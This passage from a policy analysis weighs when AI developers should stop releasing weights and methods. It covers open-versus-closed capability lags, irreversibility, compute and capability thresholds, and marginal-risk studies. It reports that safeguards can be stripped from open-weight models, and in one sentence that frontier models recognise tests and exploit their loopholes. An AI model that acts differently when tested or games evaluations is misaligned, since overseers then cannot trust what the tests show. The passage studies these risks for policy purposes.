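Other comparisons cover many more models. Epoch AI found that between January 2023 and October 2025 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by three months on average. From 1 January to 28 May 2026, the average gap was four months, or eight points on Epoch's index.

For each day of that period, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated the index many times from resampled benchmark results, and it counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. This is a lenient test, and when Epoch AI required a higher score outright, the lag rose to six months.

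The measured lag also depends on the date it is counted from. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, between the closed models GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). It came out more than eight months after GPT-5, which it had overtaken, but only five months after Gemini 3 Pro, which was still ahead. Epoch's method counts from the date when closed models moved ahead, so it gives a shorter lag than counting from the release of the overtaken model.

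Epoch warned that its four-month estimate may be too low, partly because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't practise on. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Applying that factor to Epoch's estimate would give a gap of nearly eight months, though combining two studies this way gives only a rough figure.

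The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, compared open-weight and closed models on cyber attacks. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, 4 to 7 months behind closed models. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months from January to September 2025.

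AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and V4-Pro performed about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI also ran each model ten times on a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than a model seven months older than itself that had not been the leading model for cyber attacks. AISI considered the network comparison weaker evidence because it had fewer tests of this kind.

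AISI warned that these results don't show how large the gap is in other capabilities. It also said they don't predict whether open-weight developers will match the unusually large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Later tests suggest this caution was sensible. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that AISI and its US counterpart found Kimi K3 to be the best open-weight model yet at cyber attacks, but still far behind the leading US models. On 16 October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at 6 to 7 months, so the narrowing that AISI saw may have stopped.

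Lags have sometimes been much longer than four months, and a developer choosing a policy in 2023 could reasonably have expected a lag of that kind. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that open-weight developers needed more than a year to match GPT-4, which they first did with Meta's Llama 3 405B.

### What a lag between models cannot show

A rival that matches a model six months later may have known the method from the start and spent the six months buying chips, collecting data and running the training. Or it may have matched the model's score through distillation and still not know the method. The time a rival takes to match a model could therefore be longer or shorter than the time the method takes to reach that rival.

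In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to separate the effect of methods on model performance from the effect of computing power. They took 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025 and used a regression to explain each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, by its training compute, release period and developer. The release period captures progress that all developers share. The developer factor captures whatever a company does better than others with the same compute, which includes secret methods but also good data and engineering.

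In one study, computing power accounted for 80–90% of performance at the frontier. The most capable model late in the study had used nearly 5,000 times as much computing power as the leader at the start, while progress in shared methods was equivalent to only a 7.5-fold increase in computing power. Methods mattered much more for small models, where some developers used their computing power up to 61 times as efficiently as others. If this is right, withholding methods does little to keep a well-funded rival from the frontier, but may do more to stop a poorer group from building a cheap and fairly capable model.

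That conclusion may already be out of date for reasoning models. Mertens and colleagues estimated computing power from a model's size and the amount of training text, which can leave out what was used for the reinforcement learning behind o1 and R1. The regression also estimates a single advantage for each developer over the whole period, so it can't measure how quickly an advantage disappeared once rivals learned the method.

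The open-weight lag is also the wrong measure for Bostrom's argument, because the danger he describes comes from the developers closest to the lead, and most of those are closed. In February 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each released a model that scored between 155.3 and 156.6 on Epoch AI's index, a spread smaller than the uncertainty in any of the scores. These companies withhold methods from one another, but secrecy has not given any of them a lead that shows up in released models. They may be rediscovering each other's methods, hiring each other's staff or simply buying similar amounts of computing.

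Open-weight developers catch up partly by reading what others publish, so the lag would probably grow if everyone stopped publishing. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) finds about 2.3 times as many record-setting advances in phases when participants could see the current best solution as in phases when they couldn't. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) forecasts that developers with small computing budgets will eventually catch up, but the forecast assumes that everyone benefits from better methods. The paper notes that secrecy could slow the process substantially, though it could not prevent it in the long run unless shared progress stopped completely. Four months is the delay while DeepSeek and others publish, and it may badly underestimate the delay if they all stopped.

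Lists of cases like o1 and R1 also have a selection effect, because outsiders learn about a secret method when someone else reproduces or reveals it. A method that a company has kept to itself for three years won't appear on such a list.

### Four months in the lead-cost formula

Despite these problems, four months is a reasonable starting value for the diffusion time, and seven months is a reasonable second value for testing how much the answer depends on it. The table uses both to calculate the lead that a developer loses by publishing. It also includes a third value of 16 months, roughly the time between the releases of GPT-4 and Llama 3 405B.

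| Diffusion time | Published 12 months before the critical period | 6 months before | 3 months before | At its start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 7 months | 0 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 16 months | 4 | 10 | 13 | 16 |

The zeros in the top row are a reason to close late, since they mean that the developer can keep the benefits of openness until very near the end. But the last number in that row is also a reason to be sceptical of closing, because even perfect timing gains only four months, less than the six months of control work in Bostrom's example.

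Both readings follow from the same short diffusion time but differ on whether a few months at the end are worth having. If the time a method takes to spread is random and averages four months, as in Commey's model, the developer has a 22% chance of keeping the method to itself for at least six months (exp(−6/4) ≈ 0.22). With an average of seven months, the chance is 42%. Those odds are poor for a safety plan that relies on secrecy alone, but they could matter to a developer already a few months ahead because of greater computing power.

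The late-closing reading also requires the developer to recognise when the critical period is only a few months away. If it waits until three months before the start, as in the third column, it has already lost one month of a four-month lead, or four months of a seven-month lead. Closing earlier avoids this loss but gives up more of the benefits of publishing. With a diffusion time of 16 months, the developer would have to stop publishing more than a year ahead, when it is much harder to tell that the critical period is coming.

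## What cannot be undone after early openness

A developer that moves from open to closed can withhold only what it hasn't yet released. Starting open and closing later therefore works only if the earlier releases do little harm once the critical period arrives. People keep their copies of the weights, rivals still know the published methods, and the tools, businesses and expectations that grew up around open models continue without the developer. Some of these effects matter much less after a few years, though nobody can undo them.

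### Copies of weights

A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it if something goes wrong. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI open-weight model that people download more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. If testers found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could publish a corrected version and ask people to switch. Hugging Face could delete the files, which would make the model harder to find. But anyone who already had a copy could keep using and sharing it.

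People who have a model's weights can also remove its safeguards, and Casper and colleagues conclude that defences can only increase the work this takes. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, and found that none reliably kept its safeguards.

A developer may do better to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start by filtering the training data. According to Casper and colleagues, several teams have greatly reduced their models' knowledge of biological risks this way. One team used less than 1% of the model's training compute for filtering, but also removed many harmless documents. Another found that filtering didn't work on gpt-oss. Filtering may also be less suitable for some dangers, such as cyberattacks, because attacking and defending a computer network require much of the same knowledge.

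Even if researchers solve these problems, the solution will only protect models released afterwards. A developer that releases weights early releases them with the safeguards of that time and can't add better ones to copies other people hold.

The effects of releasing a model can fade even if copies of it last forever. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* treats reversibility as a matter of degree, which depends partly on how far an action's effects would fade on their own. Open-weight models are only months behind the frontier, so newer models soon overtake an old release, which is then of little use to a company racing to build the most capable system.

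Openly released models become outdated as better ones appear. This eases Bostrom's worry about a closer race, because a model's effect on the race depends on how it compares with its rivals. It does less to ease worries about misuse. A model that can guide an amateur through a serious attack today will still be able to in five years, however much better the newest models are. Its danger falls only if defenders have blocked the attack by then. Software maintainers can often do that fairly quickly by fixing the flaws a model can exploit, but a defence against a new disease may take years to develop.

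### Published methods

A developer cannot take back a method after publishing it. Other developers now know DeepSeek's recipe for R1, and they would still know it if DeepSeek stopped publishing. But publication affects the AI race only temporarily if rivals would have had the method within months anyway.

The effects of publication last longer when rivals build on the published idea, or when publication changes who works in the field. For example, a student who learns from published code may later work for a less careful company. A few methods might have stayed secret for years, in which case publishing them gave up a much longer lead. A developer can't easily tell in advance which methods these are, because it doesn't know what its rivals are about to find.

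### The ecosystem around open models

Meta's LLaMA shows how much people can build on a single set of weights, even when the developer didn't mean everyone to have them. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied. About a week later someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. In March the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program that let people run the smaller models on an ordinary laptop. That month a Stanford team also released Alpaca, a version of the smallest LLaMA model trained to follow instructions. The team used 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model and spent less than $600.

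The original LLaMA models mostly continued whatever text a user typed, so Alpaca was a large change for very little money. A model's abilities at release are therefore a poor guide to what people will later get out of it. The same weights can become more useful as people work on them, which is another reason to be careful with the claim that old weights lose importance.

Stanford soon took its public demonstration of Alpaca offline because of the running costs and the model's false statements. The training data and code stayed online, and other groups used them. Meta could ask websites to remove the leaked weights, but the program llama.cpp didn't contain any. It later ran models from many other developers, so it would have stayed useful even if every copy of LLaMA had disappeared.

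The leak also shows that sharing weights with a limited group can have much the same result as releasing them to everyone. Meta chose who received the files but relied on each recipient to keep them private.

Soon after a US executive order of October 2023 asked for evidence on the risks and benefits of open models, CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, described the communities of researchers and companies that had formed around sites such as Hugging Face. It also noted that DeepSeek in China, Mistral AI in France and TII in the United Arab Emirates were already releasing capable open models, though it couldn't tell how far American releases had helped them. Once a country or company has learned to build its own open models, it no longer needs the developer whose releases it learned from, so that developer's decision to close later has less effect on it.

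The ecosystem has grown since then, but nobody has a good measure of it. Casper and colleagues refer to thousands of open-weight text models that people have trained specifically to disable safeguards. They also describe models that go through several rounds of modification, often in different countries, which makes it hard to tell who is responsible for a harm. Download counts help only a little, because the same user may download gpt-oss-120b many times and the count doesn't show what anyone does with it.

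When one developer stops releasing weights, its users can keep the models they have or switch to another developer's, often with the same tools. The change still affects which models they can get next, but it leaves them with more options than if nobody had built on the earlier releases.

### The value of waiting

Economists in the 1970s studied similar decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area when the value of preserving it is still uncertain. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. A government that keeps the forest can still build the road next year, but it can't get the same forest back after building the road. If the government will know more next year, keeping the forest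 has an extra value that a simple comparison of average costs and benefits leaves out. A planner who relies on that comparison will therefore take irreversible steps too often, even if the planner isn't averse to risk.

The same reasoning applies to releasing a model's weights. In an invented example with two periods, a model has an 80% chance of being harmless, in which case an open release is worth 10 in each period. It has a 20% chance of being harmful, in which case the release is worth 10 in the first period and −60 in the second. A developer that waits learns during the first period which kind of model it has.

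| The developer's choice | If the model is harmless (80%) | If it is harmful (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now, with no way to withdraw | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 − 60 = −50 | 6 |
| Wait, and release only if harmless | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Release now, and withdraw if harmful | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 0 = 10 | 18 |

A developer that compares releasing now only with never releasing will release, because releasing now is worth 6 and never releasing is worth 0. But waiting is worth 8, so releasing now is a mistake even though it's beneficial on average. If the developer could withdraw the model, releasing now would be worth 18 and there would be no reason to wait. In this example, irreversibility reduces the value of releasing now by 12.

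The extra value of waiting comes entirely from what the developer expects to learn. If it learned nothing, a release in the second period would be worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4, so it wouldn't release then, and waiting would be worth 0. Learning raises the value of waiting to 8. Economists call this increase the quasi-option value. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, explain it as a tax that someone who ignores the chance to learn should add to the cost of an irreversible action. Here the tax lowers the expected value of releasing now from 6 to −2, so the developer would correctly decide not to release yet. OECD's *Quasi-option value* uses the term a little differently, for the gain from waiting over the best choice available without waiting, which here is 8 − 6 = 2.

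A simple rule covers other numbers. Let b be the benefit in each period, p the chance that the model is harmful, and H the size of the harm. Releasing now is worth b + (1 − p)b − pH, and waiting is worth (1 − p)b. The developer gets the second-period benefit of a harmless model either way, so waiting is better whenever:

pH > b

In the example, pH is 12 and b is 10. If the chance of harm were below one in six, the developer should release at once. At 10%, releasing now would be worth 13 and waiting 9. Fisher and Hanemann quote a similar caution from Arrow and Fisher's paper, that an irreversible action may still be worth taking. Irreversibility lowers the value of the action, but the decision-maker still has to weigh it against the alternatives as usual.

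The developer could also keep the weights and let people use the model on its servers, which is much closer to being reversible. Suppose this limited access is worth only 5 in the first period, because people can't modify the model or study it closely. If the developer then releases the weights only when the model turns out to be harmless, the expected value is 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 13. That's better than either releasing the weights at once or withholding the model entirely.

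Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, report that the original argument holds for all-or-nothing choices such as the one in the table. Economists have disagreed about how far it extends to choices of degree, such as how much of a forest to clear, though Narain and colleagues argue that it holds widely there too. A developer deciding how much of its work to publish faces a choice of degree.

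### When waiting isn't worth it

The example assumes that the developer finds out for certain whether its model is harmful, but real tests will miss some dangers. If the tests never reject a harmless model but catch only five in six harmful ones, waiting is worth 8 − 0.2 × (1/6) × 60 = 6, the same as releasing at once. With less reliable tests, waiting is worse than releasing at once. A developer that wants to justify waiting should be able to say what it expects to learn and how.

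A developer might also learn more by releasing the model. Fisher and Hanemann accept that if the only way to learn about an irreversible action is to carry out some of it, the case for doing so gets stronger. They give the example of oil companies, which may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil under the sea. They contrast this with the medicinal value of wild plants, which biologists can study without clearing the land.

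Without releasing its model, a developer can modify it in the ways outsiders would and see what it becomes capable of. But it's much harder to learn in advance how many criminals will bother to use an open model, or how quickly defenders will adapt. This supports early openness to some extent, because releasing weak models lets people find out how open models behave in the world before the stakes are high. It doesn't support releasing a much stronger model if people could learn the same thing from a weak one.

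Defenders also learn from open weights. Casper and colleagues note that the release of R1 allowed independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. Such research could make a later harmful release less damaging. In the example, waiting is no longer better once the harm from a bad release falls from 60 to 50. However, criminals would have the same weights as the researchers and might learn faster.

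In the example, the only loss from waiting is the first-period benefit. The OECD points out that waiting can also do irreversible damage, as when governments postpone action on climate change while the planet keeps warming. With AI, researchers might cure a disease later than they could have, or defenders might not find a security flaw in time. Since waiting scores only 2 higher than immediate release in the example, any additional harm from waiting greater than 2 makes immediate release the better choice. Waiting also achieves little if another developer will soon release an equally capable model, because most of the harm from release would then happen anyway.

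All of these results depend on how large the benefits and harms are, which nobody knows for a frontier model. The same difficulty arises in decisions about land. In a study of Costa Rican forests that the OECD describes, Bulte and colleagues found that the value of waiting justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than basic questions such as how much the forest was worth to people in other countries. In a decision about releasing model weights, an error in the estimated harm could easily be larger than the whole advantage of waiting.

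### Whether early openness makes closing harder

A developer choosing a general policy on openness faces a similar problem. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* argues that openness has fewer drawbacks early than late, but note 25 adds that starting open could have an important opportunity cost if it's easier to go from closed to open than to go back. A developer that starts closed can publish its papers and weights later, whereas one that starts open has already given up part of that choice. This loss is easy to overlook because it isn't an immediate effect of any release.

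Copies and knowledge that are already out can't be taken back, and Bostrom described two ways that openness itself might also become hard to reverse. A norm of openness could become established among developers, or a developer could make commitments that it can't easily get out of. He expected this to keep the race close for longer, but he also saw a benefit, because rivals find it easier to cooperate when they can trust a developer to stay open.

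A developer that plans to close later earns little of that trust if it keeps closing easy. But if it makes its openness hard to reverse, it may be unable to close when it needs to.

OpenAI's history suggests that early openness doesn't strongly commit an individual company to staying open. OpenAI promised to publish but later withheld the training details of o1, and neither criticism nor Musk's lawsuit made it restore its original policy. One company is a small sample, and OpenAI's Charter had at least warned that it would publish less. Still, if closing were very difficult for a company that had started open, it should have been especially difficult for OpenAI, which has "open" in its name.

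A norm of openness could still affect the wider field. Bostrom suggested that openness might make the culture among AI researchers more hostile to control by governments or companies. Sutskever had defended sharing as a way to recruit, and people who joined a laboratory because they could publish may be the first to leave when they can't, taking their knowledge with them.

Companies that build on open models also have a commercial reason to oppose restrictions. CSET quotes the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who warned that requiring licences for large models would impede open-source development and slow innovation. But CSET notes that some people who favour opening today's models may oppose opening more dangerous ones later. Support for early openness therefore needn't become a rule that every future model must be open, particularly if developers say at each release that they aren't promising to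 open the next model.

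## How a developer can choose the point at which to stop releasing

A developer that makes no promise to open its next model still has to decide which model to withhold first. Neither Sutskever's email nor the OpenAI Charter gave a test for this. Lawmakers, researchers and developers have since proposed several, based on how much computing power was used in training, what dangerous things the model can do, how much it adds to what people can already do, or how well society could cope with misuse.

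| Trigger | What it measures | Who usually measures it | Why it may come too late | Why it may come too early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Arithmetic operations used in training | The developer, which reports to a regulator | A better method makes a small model dangerous | A large model may be harmless |
| Dangerous capability | Performance on tests of, for example, biology or hacking | The developer, sometimes with outside testers | Testers don't bring out everything the model can do | Success on a test doesn't carry over to a real attack |
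| Marginal risk | Danger beyond what existing tools allow | The developer or outside researchers | Many small additions become a large one | The comparison leaves out tools that criminals already have |
| Readiness of defences | How well likely victims and authorities could cope | No single body | Only the best-funded defenders are ready | Defenders adapt faster than expected |

### Training compute and the EU's open-source exemption

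Compute is the easiest of these to measure, because a developer can work it out before training starts. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^24 operations. With 20 trillion tokens it needs about 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold in the European Union's AI Act.

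The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, meaning a risk specific to the most advanced models that could significantly affect the EU market. The European Commission can also designate models as posing this risk, according to a copy of its guidelines hosted by PPC Land (2025), so a developer can't assume that a smaller model is exempt from the rules.

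A company that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, and meets certain transparency conditions, may be exempt from some of the duties that other developers have. This exemption ends for models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that developers of these models must also notify the Commission and take steps to ensure the models' safety and security, even if the models are open source. These duties began on 2 August 2025. According to *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Commission's power to enforce them followed a year later, and developers of models that were on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

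Developers can still release the weights of a model above the 10^25 line, but the line makes an open release more demanding. That is probably as much as a compute figure can justify. A high figure is a good reason to test a model carefully, but a poor reason to withhold it. Compute doesn't reflect improvements in method, such as the one behind DeepSeek's R1, or what a small model gains when a developer distills it from a large one. A company could also use 10^25 operations inefficiently, or filter most of the dangerous biology out of its training data, and end up with a model that adds little danger in that field.

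### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

Several developers, including Meta, have set thresholds based on capability instead. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability levels in each of three fields. The levels concern severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

| Field | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
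| Biology and chemistry | The model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | It lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | It automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws automatically | It finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems by itself, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal |
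| AI self-improvement | It helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would | It can do AI research without people, or speeds up progress about fivefold for several months |

If a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI requires safeguards before deploying it and security controls against theft. At the Critical threshold, it requires safeguards during development as well. OpenAI's staff run automated tests with pass marks they set in advance, and an internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the results along with other evidence and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership then decides, so whether a model has crossed a threshold is partly a matter of judgement. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the framework for including almost nothing about the tests themselves.

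These levels mainly govern access rather than weights, because most of the requirements concern deployment. Releasing the weights of an existing model can require a new review, but OpenAI has no explicit rule against releasing those of a High model. It lists three ways to show that malicious users can't do severe harm with such a model: the model reliably refuses to help them, monitors catch them in time, or OpenAI gives access only to people it trusts. Monitoring and vetting don't work once anyone can download the weights, and people can train refusals away. So in practice, High is close to the limit for open weights, unless the developer can show that it kept the dangerous knowledge out of the model.

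OpenAI's framework has no rule on when to stop publishing methods. The gap is strange in the self-improvement category, because the leader in Bostrom's race would want to keep its rivals from learning how to automate AI research. At the High level, the category requires only security controls, which make the method harder to steal but don't prevent OpenAI from publishing it.

OpenAI designated a model as Critical for the first time on 1 September 2026, when it concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company still planned to release the model soon, at first limiting its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Even at the highest level, then, OpenAI planned to restrict who could use certain abilities rather than keep the model inside the company. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of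 cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had already announced that the company needed an approach that went beyond the framework.

### Tests that the strongest models have outgrown

Capability thresholds depend on tests that can distinguish a dangerous model from a slightly weaker one. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score shows that a model is at least as good as the test requires, but not how much better it is. OpenAI also suspected that some of the test material was in Astra's training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently.

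OpenAI reported that Astra did much better on the new test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. But the test has only 20 tasks, so its results are imprecise. If a model tries each task once and solves half of them, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points either way. OpenAI also relied partly on experts who had Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system, where it found new flaws and combined them into complete attacks. This evidence is more convincing than a benchmark score, but it takes longer to produce, and other developers can't easily repeat the work on their own models.

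Some models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. OpenAI treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, partly because people keep finding better ways to use models after release.

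A developer can allow for these problems by acting before its tests give a clear answer. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached Critical. OpenAI tightened its controls straight away, 25 days before it made the designation. A developer that follows this rule will have more false alarms than one that waits for proof, but it won't treat an unclear result as permission to carry on.

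A developer could also use a measure with no obvious ceiling. When OpenAI proposed shared limits on superintelligence in late 2026, it suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code. A model's skill at predicting text is also at best indirect evidence of whether it can help someone build a weapon.

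### What marginal risk compares

Even a perfect capability test wouldn't settle whether to release a model, because criminals may already have something just as useful. Marginal risk is the danger that a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. An earlier policy brief had recommended thinking in these terms, as *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) records. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the idea into a method with six steps. For fraudulent emails that a criminal tailors to each victim, an analyst would:

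1. Describe the threat, including who would send the emails and with what resources.
2. Estimate how much of this fraud happens without open models.
3. Find out how well existing defences, such as spam filters, deal with it.
4. Look for evidence that open models make it worse than existing technology or closed models do.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to the increase.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

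Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They concluded that the studies hadn't shown by themselves that open models increased the risk, not that the studies were wrong. They found the marginal risk low when they applied the steps to automated searches for software flaws. They found it considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because people can adapt open image models to depict a particular person and run them on a phone or laptop.

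The method therefore doesn't always favour release, and its results depend heavily on the choice of baseline. OpenAI's definition of High in biology uses a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021, so a dangerous ability doesn't become acceptable merely because other developers have released models that have it. Comparing a model with today's best open-weight models better shows what its release would change. But that baseline rises with every release, so each developer can use the previous release to justify its own.

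Suppose developers accept any release that is at most 10% more capable than the best open model. After eight releases, open models could be more than twice as capable (1.1^8 ≈ 2.14), though every release followed the rule. OpenAI's framework has a clause that lets the company adjust its safeguards after a rival's less careful release, and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of that clause.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their method doesn't weigh risks against benefits and that it can't cover dangers nobody has thought of. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* adds that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with a baseline. It also points out that a comparison at release doesn't settle how much harm may follow, since people can keep modifying the model. It recommends deciding in advance what should trigger a new comparison, though by then the developer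 can no longer withdraw the weights.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

OpenAI used a marginal-risk comparison before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Other developers had mostly reported how often their open models refused dangerous requests, which isn't much use when people can remove the refusals. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) asked how dangerous gpt-oss could become if a skilled attacker with at least a million dollars' worth of computing power modified it. They made versions that no longer refused and were as capable in biology and hacking as they could make them. They left out self-improvement because they considered the model far from High capability in that area.

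They compared the biology version with three open-weight models, DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking, and with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below High. The modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It was generally more capable than the other open-weight models, but on most of the tests at least one of them scored about as well as the unmodified gpt-oss or better. On further tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the modified versions did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with web browsing.

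The hacking evaluation compared gpt-oss only with o3, and gpt-oss did worse on the hacking challenges. No model got through the simulated computer networks without hints. When every model scores zero, a test can't show how close any of them is to succeeding.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities already available but wouldn't significantly advance the frontier. This contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. At that time OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology and let people use it only on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI released the weights of only the model it considered less capable, which fits the unwritten ceiling in its framework.

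The comparison may overstate or understate what gpt-oss gave attackers. The researchers didn't modify the other open-weight models to the same extent, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do and overestimated what gpt-oss would add. But for biology they used a version of o3 without refusals, which the public couldn't get, to represent what an attacker might obtain by getting round o3's safeguards. If those safeguards work fairly well, gpt-oss gave attackers more than the comparison with o3 suggests.

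Wallace and colleagues also warned against relying on marginal risk alone, because a series of small steps could bring open models to High or Critical without any obvious jump. They thought even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

### Whether defenders are ready

How much harm a capability can do depends on the defences against it. A developer could therefore wait to release a model until, for example, software companies had fixed the flaws it can find, or health authorities could detect and treat the diseases it might help someone spread. But nobody is responsible for collecting information about these defences for release decisions, and a developer is poorly placed to judge how well hospitals or power companies protect themselves.

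Sexual images made without consent show why capability can't replace this trigger. The models that make them are far from the frontier and would never reach a threshold defined by thousands of deaths. They still do a lot of harm because defences are weak. Websites can remove the images, but people also share them through anonymous or encrypted channels.

An assessment of defences that covers only the best defenders may be too optimistic. Kapoor and colleagues' favourable conclusion about software flaws depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools and using them. In early 2024 they knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the search for flaws with open models. By September 2026 Astra could build a complete attack on a well-protected browser, and open-weight models were only months behind closed ones. A developer deciding now whether to release a model can't rely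 on the 2024 conclusion.

A developer can also be too pessimistic, since the same models help people find and fix flaws. OpenAI planned to give more defenders access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities after the first testers. If open-weight models with similar abilities arrive six or seven months later, defenders have about that long to prepare. A trigger based on defences could also let a developer openly release a model it had withheld, once the most serious flaws were fixed.

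### How far below the dangerous level to start closing

Whichever measure a developer uses, it can't wait until a model reaches the dangerous level, because closing takes time. The developer may have to protect its weights against theft, set up a way to vet users and change what its staff can publish. Let C be the dangerous level, D the number of months in which capability doubles, and L the number of months between the first warning and the end of closing. Capability grows by a factor of 2^(L/D) in that time, so the developer should start closing at:

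trigger = C / 2^(L/D)

If capability doubles every four months and closing takes six months, the trigger is C / 2^1.5, or about 35% of the dangerous level, C. Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous when it can complete cyberattacks that would take a human expert 20 hours. It should start closing when its models can complete attacks that would take an expert about seven hours.

| Time that closing takes | Capability doubles every 4 months | Every 7 months | Every 12 months |
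|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 84% | 91% | 94% |
| 3 months | 59% | 74% | 84% |
| 6 months | 35% | 55% | 71% |
| 12 months | 13% | 30% | 50% |

A developer that prepares in advance to close can stay open longer. If it cuts the time it needs to close from six months to one, it can wait until its models reach 84% of the dangerous level instead of 35%, which gives the public five more months of open releases at no extra risk.

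The calculation needs a scale on which doubling is meaningful, such as the length of tasks a model can complete. A score of 35% on a benchmark doesn't mean that a model is 35% of the way to being dangerous. The calculation also assumes that the developer measures capability continuously and correctly. If the developer tests only every two months, a model could pass the trigger just after a test, so the developer should allow eight months and start closing at 25%. If the tests also detect only half of the model's capability, the developer should start when they show 12.5%.

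Capability doesn't grow smoothly either. A developer whose current model is at 34% hasn't reached the trigger, but if the next model is twice as capable, that model will be at 68% and, at the same rate of growth, only about two months from the dangerous level. Testing models during training would give an earlier warning.

In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model that it treated as having reached the High level in cybersecurity. By 7 August, it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. On that timeline, a developer that began a six-month closing process at High would have had almost no time to spare.

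With each allowance for error, the developer also gives up some of the benefits of openness. At 35%, it starts to withhold its work six months before the work would become dangerous, and at 12.5%, a year before. If the dangerous level turns out to be higher than expected, or progress slows, the developer gives up these benefits for even longer.

### Why weights, methods and safety techniques need different triggers

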